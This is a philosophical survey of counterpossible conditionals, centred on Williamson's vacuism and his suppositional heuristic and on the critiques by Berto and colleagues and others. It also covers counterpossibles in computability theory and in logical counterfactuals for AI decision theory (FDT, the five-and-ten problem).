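The heuristic also accounts for arithmetical examples. "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3" seems false, because we know that the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But a slightly longer deduction supports it. 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would 289 + 1, which is 290. Williamson compares such cases to a race. As we develop an impossible supposition, we accept whichever of B and ¬B we reach first, reject the other and stop looking. He thinks nonvacuists mistake a difference in how quickly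 we reach these conclusions for a difference in how close impossible worlds are.

### Evidence for the heuristic

Berto and colleagues call this explanation "worryingly ad hoc". They say that the only evidence for HCC* comes from the intuitions that Williamson wants to explain away.

That is too strong. Williamson cites a 2005 article in *Psychological Review* by Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over. He takes it to show that people treat two conditionals with the same antecedent and contradictory consequents as inconsistent, whether they begin "if it is" or "if it were". He had appealed to psychological evidence of this kind in his Amsterdam paper, before Berto, French, Priest and Ripley wrote their reply.

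However, this evidence does not show that people are mistaken about Hobbes. Nonvacuists can agree that opposite conditionals with a possible antecedent are never both true, so people who treat them as inconsistent are usually right on either theory. Williamson needs a separate reason to think that opposite conditionals are sometimes both true. He offers one in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* (2025), a later account of how he came to his view. There he considers the Russell set, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set both belonged to itself and did not, it would belong to itself. Under the same supposition, it would also not belong to itself. Both conditionals seem obvious, because a conjunction counterfactually implies its parts.

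### Rain and Tuesday

Berto and colleagues use an example of the same form against him:

(12) If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining.

(13) If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining.

Both (12) and (13) seem true, but someone who accepted (12) and applied HCC* would reject (13). Berto and colleagues conclude that people do not use HCC* generally, even where it would be easy to apply.

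Since Williamson accepts both (12) and (13), the dispute about them is psychological. He says people can suppress a heuristic, as mathematicians do when they accept both (7) and (8) in the proof about primes. In that case he can point to a leftover feeling that the two conditionals conflict. With (12) and (13) there is hardly any such feeling, and accepting both takes no training. It seems more likely that people never apply HCC* here than that they suppress it.

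The next pair is more damaging:

(14) If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday.

(15) If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday.

Berto and colleagues judge both conditionals to be false. HCC* leads people to reject one conditional only after they accept the other, so it cannot explain why people who accept neither would reject either.

Berto and colleagues' last objection is to the route by which HCC* leads to a judgement. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, Williamson said that we evaluate a counterfactual by imagining that the antecedent holds and checking whether the consequent holds too. They find this account plausible but see no place in it for HCC*. To reject (1) by HCC*, we would first have to evaluate (2) and then return to (1). They think it simpler to imagine that Hobbes squared the circle, notice that the children do not generally care, and reject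 (1) directly. Similarly, someone who tests whether B follows from A in a formal proof system does not have to test ¬B first.

### The suppositional procedure

Williamson read these criticisms in draft. In the notes to his 2017 paper he thanks the four logicians and says that their critique prompted "important amplifications of the discussion of heuristics". The Amsterdam paper had introduced HCC* first and then observed that it fits a well-supported psychological model, on which people judge a conditional by supposing its antecedent. The 2017 paper begins with that model, which Williamson calls the suppositional procedure:

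Suppose A, and assess B within that supposition. Then take the same attitude to A □→ B outside the supposition.

HCC* is now a by-product:

1. Suppose you accept A □→ B. By the procedure, you accept B under the supposition of A.
2. Normally, someone who accepts B under a supposition rejects ¬B under it.
3. By the procedure again, you reject A □→ ¬B.

This removes the need to consider (2). Under the supposition that Hobbes squared the circle, we reject "the children cared", and so we reject (1). Berto and colleagues recommended almost exactly this direct method, but their printed reply still treats HCC* as Williamson's explanation and does not address this one. The two sides now largely agree on how people come to judge (1) false, but disagree on whether the method is reliable when the antecedent is impossible.

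In his later account, Williamson criticises HCC* much as they do. A rule only for rejecting conditionals is useless unless people have some other way of accepting them, and if they have one, it is unclear why they need the rule. He writes that this left him in "an unstable position" until he generalised the rule into the suppositional procedure.

The procedure also deals better with (12) and (13). The supposition that it is raining and not raining contains both consequents, so one can accept each of them within it. However, step 2 of the derivation of HCC* then fails for openly contradictory suppositions.

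Williamson's heuristic does not explain why (14) and (15) seem false, as Berto and colleagues report they do. Suppose that it is raining and not raining, and ask whether it is Tuesday. If you do not know what day it is, you suspend judgement, because neither rain nor its absence settles whether it is Tuesday. In his 2025 paper Williamson says explicitly that someone who suspends judgement on the consequent under the supposition also suspends judgement on the conditional. The heuristic therefore predicts that we will be undecided about (14) and (15). An example in Williamson's 2017 paper looks similar but does not have this problem. It seems false that a shirt would have been green if it had been both red all over and not red, and the heuristic can explain why, since a red shirt is not green.

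Williamson could reply that people merely decline to accept (14) and (15), rather than rejecting them. Or he could change the procedure so that we reject a conditional whenever its consequent fails in some imagined situations, which is how Berto and colleagues understand the direct method. He has some reason to make this change anyway, because the same difficulty arises when the antecedent is possible. Suppose that nobody tossed a fair coin. On Lewis's theory, which Williamson prefers to Stalnaker's on this point, "if it had been tossed, it would have come up heads" and "if it had been tossed, it would have come up tails" are both false. But someone who supposes that the coin was tossed is undecided about whether it came up heads, so under the unmodified procedure they should suspend judgement on both conditionals.

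The intuition about Tuesday is also less stable than the one about rain. A person who knows that today is Tuesday may well accept (14), because strange weather would not change the date. Berto and colleagues' semantics also suggests that (14) is true if the day is held fixed. Both conditionals are false only in a context that leaves the day open.

### Is the procedure fallible on any view?

Berto and colleagues could accept the procedure and say it gives the right answer about (1). Williamson therefore argues that nobody can regard it as fully reliable.

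His first argument returns to the proof about primes. Supposing that p is the largest prime, we deduce that p! + 1 is both prime and composite, and we reject this as absurd. By the procedure, we should then reject (9), the conditional from that supposition to that conclusion, but we assert (9) when we explain the proof. His second argument uses a sentence so absurd that we would reject it under any supposition, including itself. The procedure would then have us reject "if it were so, it would be so", which is an instance of REFLEXIVITY and true on both theories.

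A third argument concerns probability. The natural way to extend the procedure to degrees of confidence is to set one's confidence in A □→ B equal to P(B | A), the probability of B given A. If A is a contradiction, it entails both B and ¬B, so P(B | A) and P(¬B | A) should both be 1, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. The equation also fails for possible antecedents. Lewis and others proved that, under very general conditions, no conditional proposition can have a probability that always matches the conditional probability.

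The argument from absurd sentences is the least convincing. Supposing something ordinarily means accepting it for the sake of argument, and someone who accepts an absurd sentence in this way does not reject it within the supposition. The proof about primes is better evidence, since nonvacuists also want (9) to be true in its mathematical context. But in these examples the procedure fails because the consequent is absurd in itself, and it is not absurd for sick children to care about geometry. The examples weaken the evidence from (1) by showing that the procedure sometimes leads people to reject true counterpossibles, but they give no independent reason to think that it does so with (1).

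In his 2020 book *Suppose and Tell*, Williamson based a theory of all conditionals on the procedure. This largely answers the charge that he invented a heuristic to protect vacuism, but he now has to attribute many more errors to speakers. In 2017 these were mainly errors about conditionals with impossible antecedents, which are rare, but by 2020 they included errors about many everyday sentences. This is because he now holds that an ordinary "if" sentence without "would" is true whenever its antecedent is false. Nolan (2022), in *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, gives the example "if my roof is collapsing, my possessions will all be unharmed". On Williamson's theory this is true as long as the roof is not collapsing, though the procedure leads nearly everyone to reject it.

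Nolan also suggests that we may develop suppositions by relying on our judgements about conditionals, rather than judge conditionals by developing suppositions. We would then go on from "suppose Hobbes squared the circle" to "the children do not care" because we already accept (2). Nolan notes that suppositions behave much as nonvacuists say counterpossibles do. For example, if we suppose that no sentence of the form "A or B" is true, it would be odd to continue "so either no such sentence is true or all of them are", because the continuation is itself a sentence of that form, even though it follows by classical logic.

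If Nolan is right, supposition is not a separate test that could make us misjudge conditionals, and Williamson's explanation of the error fails. But Nolan presents the idea as an option and does not claim to have shown that it is better than Williamson's. The idea also leaves open how we judge the conditionals, which the suppositional procedure was meant to explain.

### Empty generalisations

Williamson supports his explanation with an analogy:

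(16) Every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs.

(17) Every dolphin in Oxford lacks arms and legs.

There are no dolphins in Oxford, so in modern logic both sentences are true. Yet (16) seems false, even to people who know that there are no dolphins there. Williamson suggests that we accept (17) because of what we know about dolphins, and then reject (16) by a heuristic parallel to HCC*: if you accept one of "every F is G" and "every F is not G", reject the other.

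Berto and colleagues object that the analogy begs the question. A generalisation about dolphins in Oxford is true because nothing could be a counterexample to it. Counterpossibles are like this only if there are no worlds at which their antecedents are true, and nonvacuists believe there are such worlds. The objection would succeed if Williamson were using the analogy to prove vacuism, but he uses it only to show that a strong and widespread impression of falsity can be mistaken.

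But the two cases differ in how we can discover the mistake. A two-step argument can show anyone who denies (16) that they are wrong. If not every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs, then some dolphin in Oxford lacks them, and so there is a dolphin in Oxford, which we know to be false. No comparable argument forces a nonvacuist to stop denying (1). A vacuist will say that if (1) is false, Hobbes could have squared the circle, but that step assumes vacuism.

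Williamson adds that it took "centuries of confusion" before logicians understood "every" properly. Berto and colleagues reply that the great medieval logicians were not confused. Duns Scotus, Ockham and Buridan had precise theories, in keeping with Aristotle's logic, on which "every F is G" entails "some F is G", so they counted both (16) and (17) as false. Berto and colleagues add that these logicians cannot have reached their verdicts by Williamson's heuristic, since it never leads anyone to reject both sentences.

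The historical correction is fair. The medieval theories were systematic too, which undermines the contrast Williamson draws between modern systematic theory and reliance on examples. The point about the heuristic is weaker, because Williamson is explaining how sentences strike people before they reflect, whereas Buridan and the others reached their verdicts by applying a theory.

### Knowledge of necessity

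Vacuism also matters to Williamson because of his account of how we know what is necessary or possible. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* he argues that this needs no special faculty. We can all evaluate counterfactuals, and he thinks that claims about necessity are equivalent to counterfactual claims. Writing ⊥ for a contradiction, he offers three equivalents of "necessarily A":

(a) ¬A □→ ⊥: if A were false, a contradiction would be true.

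(b) ¬A □→ A: if A were false, A would be true.

(c) Whatever were so, A would be so.

If A is necessary, ¬A is impossible, so (a) and (b) are counterpossibles, and vacuism makes them true. Without vacuism they may be false. For example, it may well be false that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, it would have been Phosphorus, even though Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus.

Berto and colleagues try to show that a nonvacuist can keep (a). They redefine ⊥ as a sentence that is true at every impossible world and at no possible one. In their semantics, the argument that (a) is equivalent to "necessarily A" runs as follows:

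1. Suppose that A is necessary. Then ¬A is true at no possible world. Every world that R_¬A leads to makes ¬A true, so every such world is impossible, and ⊥ is true there. Hence ¬A □→ ⊥ is true.
2. Conversely, suppose that ¬A □→ ⊥ is true at a possible world w. Then R_¬A leads from w only to impossible worlds. By SIC, if ¬A were possible, R_¬A would lead only to possible worlds. So ¬A is not possible, and A is necessary.

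Step 2 has the same gap as their claim that SIC validates Williamson's principle about possibility. It needs the further condition that at least one world is accessible via R_¬A whenever ¬A is possible, and adding this condition is harmless.

The other two equivalents are too strong. In this semantics (c) implies (b), since "whatever were so" covers the case where A is false, and (b) implies (a), because a world where both A and ¬A are true must be impossible. But neither implication can be reversed. (b) fails while (a) is true if R_¬A leads to an impossible world where ¬A is true and A is not. (c) fails while (b) is true if A and ¬A are both true at every world that R_¬A leads to, but some other impossible supposition leads to a world where A is not true.

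The new ⊥ is defined in terms of possibility, so an account that uses it to explain our knowledge of possibility may be circular. Berto and colleagues answer that Williamson has the same problem, because to get from (a) to the necessity of A, he must know that a contradiction could not be true, which is also modal knowledge. They add that on their approach it is trivial to know that ⊥ could not be true.

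The nonvacuist is still worse off, however. Williamson's thinker needs to know one general modal fact, that contradictions are impossible, and can then test any A by checking whether supposing ¬A leads to a contradiction. With the redefined ⊥, the thinker has to judge in each case whether the worlds where ¬A is true are impossible, which is the question (a) was meant to help answer. So Berto and colleagues show that nonvacuism is compatible with the equivalence, but not that a nonvacuist can use it to explain modal knowledge.

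Williamson's own account is in difficulty too, according to Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* Suppose that we test whether Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus by means of (b). Under the supposition that Hesperus is not Phosphorus, we accept that it is not, and so reject that it is. By the suppositional procedure we then reject (b), and wrongly conclude that the identity is not necessary. Using (c) does not help, because (b) is one of its instances. Nor does (a), if ⊥ is an ordinary contradiction and we reject contradictions under every supposition. The same reasoning applies to every necessary truth, so we would judge all of them to be contingent. Torza's argument does not assume vacuism. (In a footnote Torza credits Berto and colleagues with a semantics that validates (a) with "A and not A" in place of ⊥. That is true only of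 their specially defined ⊥, since an impossible world where ¬A is true need not make "A and not A" true.)

Torza's solution is to restrict the rule that we reject inconsistent statements under a supposition, so that it applies only when the supposition is itself consistent. HCC* then has the same restriction. This accounts for (12) and (13) and is compatible with vacuism, but it threatens Williamson's explanation of the Hobbes pair. If the restricted rule does not apply to impossible suppositions, it no longer explains why (1) seems false. (1) still seems false to people who know that nobody can square the circle, so it would not help to reply that the rule applies when people fail to notice the impossibility.

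Williamson suggests a different answer in his 2017 paper. When someone asks whether A could have been the case, he says, we can keep developing the supposition after reaching a first answer, and so allow contradictions to appear. This would explain how we recognise impossibilities. But it means we learn what is necessary by suspending our usual way of judging conditionals, which makes modal knowledge less of a by-product of ordinary counterfactual thinking than he had claimed.

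### Supposing the impossible

Berto and colleagues end by arguing that Williamson's theory of modal knowledge leads to impossible worlds. On that theory, we discover that A is necessary by supposing ¬A and deriving a contradiction. If A is necessary, we have supposed something impossible. Logicians usually analyse belief and similar attitudes in terms of the worlds compatible with them. If supposition works in the same way, some of the worlds compatible with our suppositions must be impossible.

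The argument depends on that analysis, and Williamson has an alternative. In his 2025 paper he identifies a proposition with a set of possible worlds but says that people grasp it through a particular sentence. Someone can believe that a floor has 17² tiles without believing that it has 289, although on this view the proposition is the same. He could likewise say that someone who supposes that Hobbes squared the circle and someone who supposes that 0 = 1 suppose the same impossible proposition, and that only the sentence differs. He also thinks that the imagination supplies little detail in such cases. He says he imagines Hobbes squaring the circle only vaguely, and could imagine a genuine construction in much the same way.

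Even if an account of supposition requires impossible worlds, it does not follow that those worlds affect whether a counterfactual is true. Williamson distinguishes how we judge conditionals from what makes them true. A vacuist could therefore accept that we judge (1) by considering an impossible situation in which the children do not care, but say that we get it wrong because we do so, since only possible worlds bear on its truth.

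## Counterpossibles about computation and about an agent's own choice

If people judge counterpossibles false only by mistake, as Williamson holds, no science should depend on those judgements. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that relative computability theory does. This branch of mathematics compares problems that no computer can solve. A problem is algorithmically decidable if some mechanical procedure answers each of its yes-or-no questions correctly in a finite number of steps. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that the validity problem (which sentences of predicate logic are logically valid?) is undecidable. The halting problem (which programs eventually stop?) and arithmetical truth (which sentences of arithmetic are true?) are undecidable too. Compare:

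(18) If the validity problem were algorithmically decidable, the halting problem would also be algorithmically decidable.

(19) If the validity problem were algorithmically decidable, arithmetical truth would also be algorithmically decidable.

Jenny holds that (18) is true and (19) is false. The evidence comes from oracle machines, which are idealised computers that can look up the correct answers to one problem. A machine with the answers to the validity problem can solve the halting problem, but it cannot determine which sentences of arithmetic are true. Yet both conditionals have an impossible antecedent. Algorithms are abstract objects, and on the usual view such objects exist necessarily or not at all. Since there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there could not have been one.

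Textbooks explain relative computability with conditionals like these. Problem A is reducible to problem B if A would be decidable if B were. Martin Davis asks in his 1958 textbook, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If all counterpossibles are true, every problem is reducible to every undecidable problem, and the theory can distinguish only decidable problems from undecidable ones. Jenny thinks philosophers should not accept a view of conditionals that deprives an established science of its subject matter.

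A vacuist might say that (18) is really about oracles and means that if we had the correct answers about validity, we could compute the answers about halting. That antecedent is possible. Jenny replies that another textbook author, Hartley Rogers, tests technical definitions of reducibility against an intuitive notion. Rogers rejects one definition because it misses an intuitive case of reducibility, and prefers the oracle definition because it includes that case. So readers need to understand reducibility before they learn about oracles, and Rogers explains it to them with a counterfactual.

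Jenny also rejects the suggestion that these sentences are strict conditionals. A true strict conditional stays true when its antecedent is strengthened. It seems true that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable, but this conditional becomes false if we add to its antecedent that arithmetical truth is also decidable.

In *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, Dohrn defends the vacuist on this point but remains undecided about vacuism. On Dohrn's account, people provisionally accept A □→ C when an argument that meets the standards of their field leads from A to C without relying on whether A is possible. They provisionally reject it when such an argument leads from A to ¬C and none leads from A to C. Mathematicians accept (18) because a known procedure turns answers about validity into answers about halting.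 They reject (19) because no procedure turns answers about validity into answers about arithmetic. These judgements sort the problems correctly, and the exact oracle definition then replaces them. Dohrn thinks the judgements can sort the problems correctly even if they are false, just as folk physics is false but yields many correct predictions.

Dohrn also cites Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's observation that none of Jenny's examples of negated counterfactuals comes from the writings of mathematicians. There is some evidence from biology. *Counterpossibles in science*, an experimental study with nearly the same title as Jenny's paper, reports that 86 biologists consistently judged one counterfactual true and another false, though many philosophers would call the antecedents of both impossible. Both counterfactuals were based on a well-known biological model. Dohrn can accept this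 result, since it concerns what scientists judge and not whether they are right.

Dohrn's reply shows that the mathematics could survive vacuism, but it needs a restriction much like the nonvacuist's. Anyone allowed to use the theorem that the validity problem is undecidable can derive a contradiction from the antecedent of (19), and from that the consequent. Dohrn excludes this argument by requiring people to ignore whether the antecedent is possible, while a nonvacuist excludes it by choosing worlds where the theorem fails. Dohrn and the nonvacuist can therefore agree about when to assert a counterpossible and still disagree about whether it is true.

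One advantage of Jenny's case over the Hobbes example is that it doesn't rely on intuitions about how close worlds are. Jenny gives a semantics with impossible worlds in which the mathematics of relative computability determines how similar the worlds are.

### Programs that consider their alternatives

Decision theorists need counterpossibles for a different reason. Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, and they wanted an exact definition of a good decision for such systems. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), they consider a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will take exactly one action, but to choose well it has to work out what would happen if it took each of the others.

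A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare it to the fact that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, which holds in every possible world. If a program in fact outputs 5, a conditional that begins "if it output 10" has a mathematically false antecedent, which makes it a logical counterfactual.

A computer running the program could malfunction and print 10, but that is a different supposition and usually the wrong one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it evaluates going right by imagining the damage, it will expect bad consequences and go left for a bad reason. Because the machine could go right by malfunctioning, SIC would lead a nonvacuist to a world where it malfunctions, as with the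 program that might print "Contradiction!".

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, avoids logical counterfactuals by varying only the physical act and its effects. Soares and Fallenstein object to it with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory assigns the same probability p to the other program's cooperating, whether the first cooperates or defects. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defection. But identical programs cannot act differently, so Soares and Fallenstein recommend cooperation, which gives each program 2 instead of 1.

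Functional decision theory (FDT) generalises this reasoning. The agent asks which output of its own decision function would have the best results, and it imagines every copy and every accurate prediction of that function changing too. Let F be the variable for the function's output in the agent's model of the world. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(F = a))

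Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is its observation, and V is the value of the outcome. The operation do(F = a) sets the output to a, and the graph G determines what else changes. The agent chooses the a with the highest expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that updates P on any logical sentence, even a false one. They did not know how to define it, so they require someone to supply G.

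They say that FDT needs counterpossibles, and they cite David Lewis, Daniel Cohen, and Brogaard and Salerno, among others, but neither Williamson nor Berto and colleagues. They take the problem from this literature but do not adopt a semantics from it. They call the lack of a satisfactory account FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. Yet they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if an unproved conjecture is false, even though the supposition may be contradictory. This shows that people can reason from impossible suppositions, which Williamson accepts, but not that some of the resulting conditionals are false.

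Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, come closer to the philosophical dispute. They consider what would happen to internet cryptography if P were equal to NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve). It seems that the cryptography would fail, and this would still seem right after a proof that P is not NP. But they add that a falsehood implies everything, so formally no such counterfactual is "more valid" than another. A nonvacuist would reject the step from logical to counterfactual implication. Demski and Garrabrant say they need "counterlogicals", a need that rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals, but they cite none of the philosophical work on counterpossibles.

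### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a program that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and is meant to get as much money as possible. The program, A, has access to its own code and the code of its environment, U, which pays out whatever A takes. A searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

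If A searches long enough, it takes 5, though one would expect it to take 10. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.

1. Let S be "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0".
2. Suppose S is provable. Then A finds the proof and takes 5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. U therefore pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because A does not take 10 and a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.
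4. So if S is provable, S is true. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can prove S.
5. A finds the proof and takes 5.

A false antecedent can also make an option look better than it is. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs Low, in a setting where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. A proof search for the program's best option can choose Med, because the program provably never outputs Med, and so "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" is provable.

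Both problems arise because the programs use material conditionals. Counterfactuals normally avoid such problems, but on the vacuist view they do not do so here. Suppose that the program in fact takes 5, and read "took 10" as a supposition about its mathematically determined output:

(20) If the program took 10 dollars, it would get 10 dollars.

(21) If the program took 10 dollars, it would get nothing.

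Vacuism makes both true, so these conditionals cannot show whether taking 10 is better than taking 5.

Berto and colleagues do not discuss decisions, and none of these decision theorists uses their semantics, but the semantics is easy to apply to the example. As with the Hobbes pair, the result depends on which impossible worlds are accessible. Let A now stand for "the program takes 10". If R_A leads only to a world where the program takes 10 and gets 10, (20) is true and (21) is false. If it leads only to a world where the program takes 10 and gets nothing, (20) is false and (21) is true. If it leads to both worlds, both conditionals are false.

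Berto and colleagues' conditions barely restrict R_A when A is impossible, so all three choices of R_A satisfy them. The semantics therefore makes it possible to rank the options, but it doesn't supply the R_A needed to do so. For (18) and (19), Jenny could take the ordering of worlds from an existing mathematical theory, but nobody has an equally developed theory of what depends on a program's output.

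### What to hold fixed

Context might determine R_A, as Berto and colleagues say it does in proofs by reductio. If we hold all of arithmetic fixed, as in the proof about primes, then the program's output of 5 is one of the fixed facts. The supposition that it takes 10 then leads to a contradiction, and (20) and (21) both follow. To make (21) false, we have to let some of the mathematics vary.

In the five-and-ten case, it seems obvious that we should change the output and keep the rule that the program gets what it takes. The prisoner's dilemma is harder. Suppose that both programs in fact defect, and that their codes differ but provably compute the same function. Cooperating would bring 0 if we hold the other program's output fixed, but 2 if we hold fixed that the two programs agree. Each supposition violates some mathematical truth, and nonvacuism gives no reason to prefer either. The disagreement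 between causal and functional decision theory is therefore also a disagreement about R_A.

FDT requires the agent to change everything that depends on its decision function and nothing else. A criticism that Soares and Fallenstein made of an earlier graph-based theory also applies to FDT. They asked how the agent's algorithm could be recognised in a disguised form or in another programming language, and what should happen to algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, such as those of other agents who have only an imperfect model of it. They doubted that it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic fail when a program's output differs from its actual output. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They take G as given, which leaves the same question open for FDT that Berto and colleagues leave open for counterpossibles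 by taking R_A as given.

However, FDT may not need true counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the scenarios an agent imagines as tools for comparing actions, like notes on scratch paper, and not as beliefs or possible worlds. A vacuist could accept these tools the way Dohrn accepts judgements about reducibility, as useful whether or not the corresponding conditionals differ in truth value. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that an optimal decision function must deal with such questions somehow. This is compatible with vacuism, because a method can select good actions without assigning the correct truth values to counterfactuals. The vacuist would still have to say which method to use.

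### Choosing without counterpossibles

A vacuist can also try to restate the choice using conditional probabilities, which involve no counterpossibles. A program that has not finished computing its output may be uncertain what the output will be, although it is mathematically determined. The program can then compare the money it expects given that it takes 5 with the money it expects given that it takes 10. If it is certain that it gets what it takes, it expects more given that it takes 10. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts might help, but said in 2015 that no satisfactory one existed.

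The method fails if the program knows that it will take 5. The probability that it takes 10 is then zero, and calculating the expected payoff given that it takes 10 means dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant add that a little uncertainty often does not help, because the probabilities may still be unreasonable, as in the cosmic-ray example. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose at random and learn from the results, but an action can have different consequences when it is random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose code the interviewer can read. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, but would not trust an applicant who stole as a matter of policy.

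Another way to avoid counterpossibles is to replace the impossible antecedent with a possible one. Dohrn does this for "if diamond had not been covalently bonded, it would have been a better electrical ...". Nothing could be diamond without those bonds, but the matter that is actually diamond could have lost them, and a conditional about that matter can explain the same thing. Similarly, one can say that if the machine had run a different program that takes 10, it would have received 10. This antecedent is possible because nobody had to install the actual program.

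Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of this proposal in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They object to it using Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. The prediction is about the agent's actual function. To make the prediction match the imagined action, the agent must imagine that the predictor expected the actual function to behave differently. So the agent again needs to know what would follow if that function had a different output.

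A vacuist could answer that someone might have replaced the program before the predictor examined it. The prediction would then have been about the new program, so no counterpossible is needed. A designer can use this answer to choose which program to install, but it gives no way for a running program, whose code the predictor has already read, to compare its own outputs.
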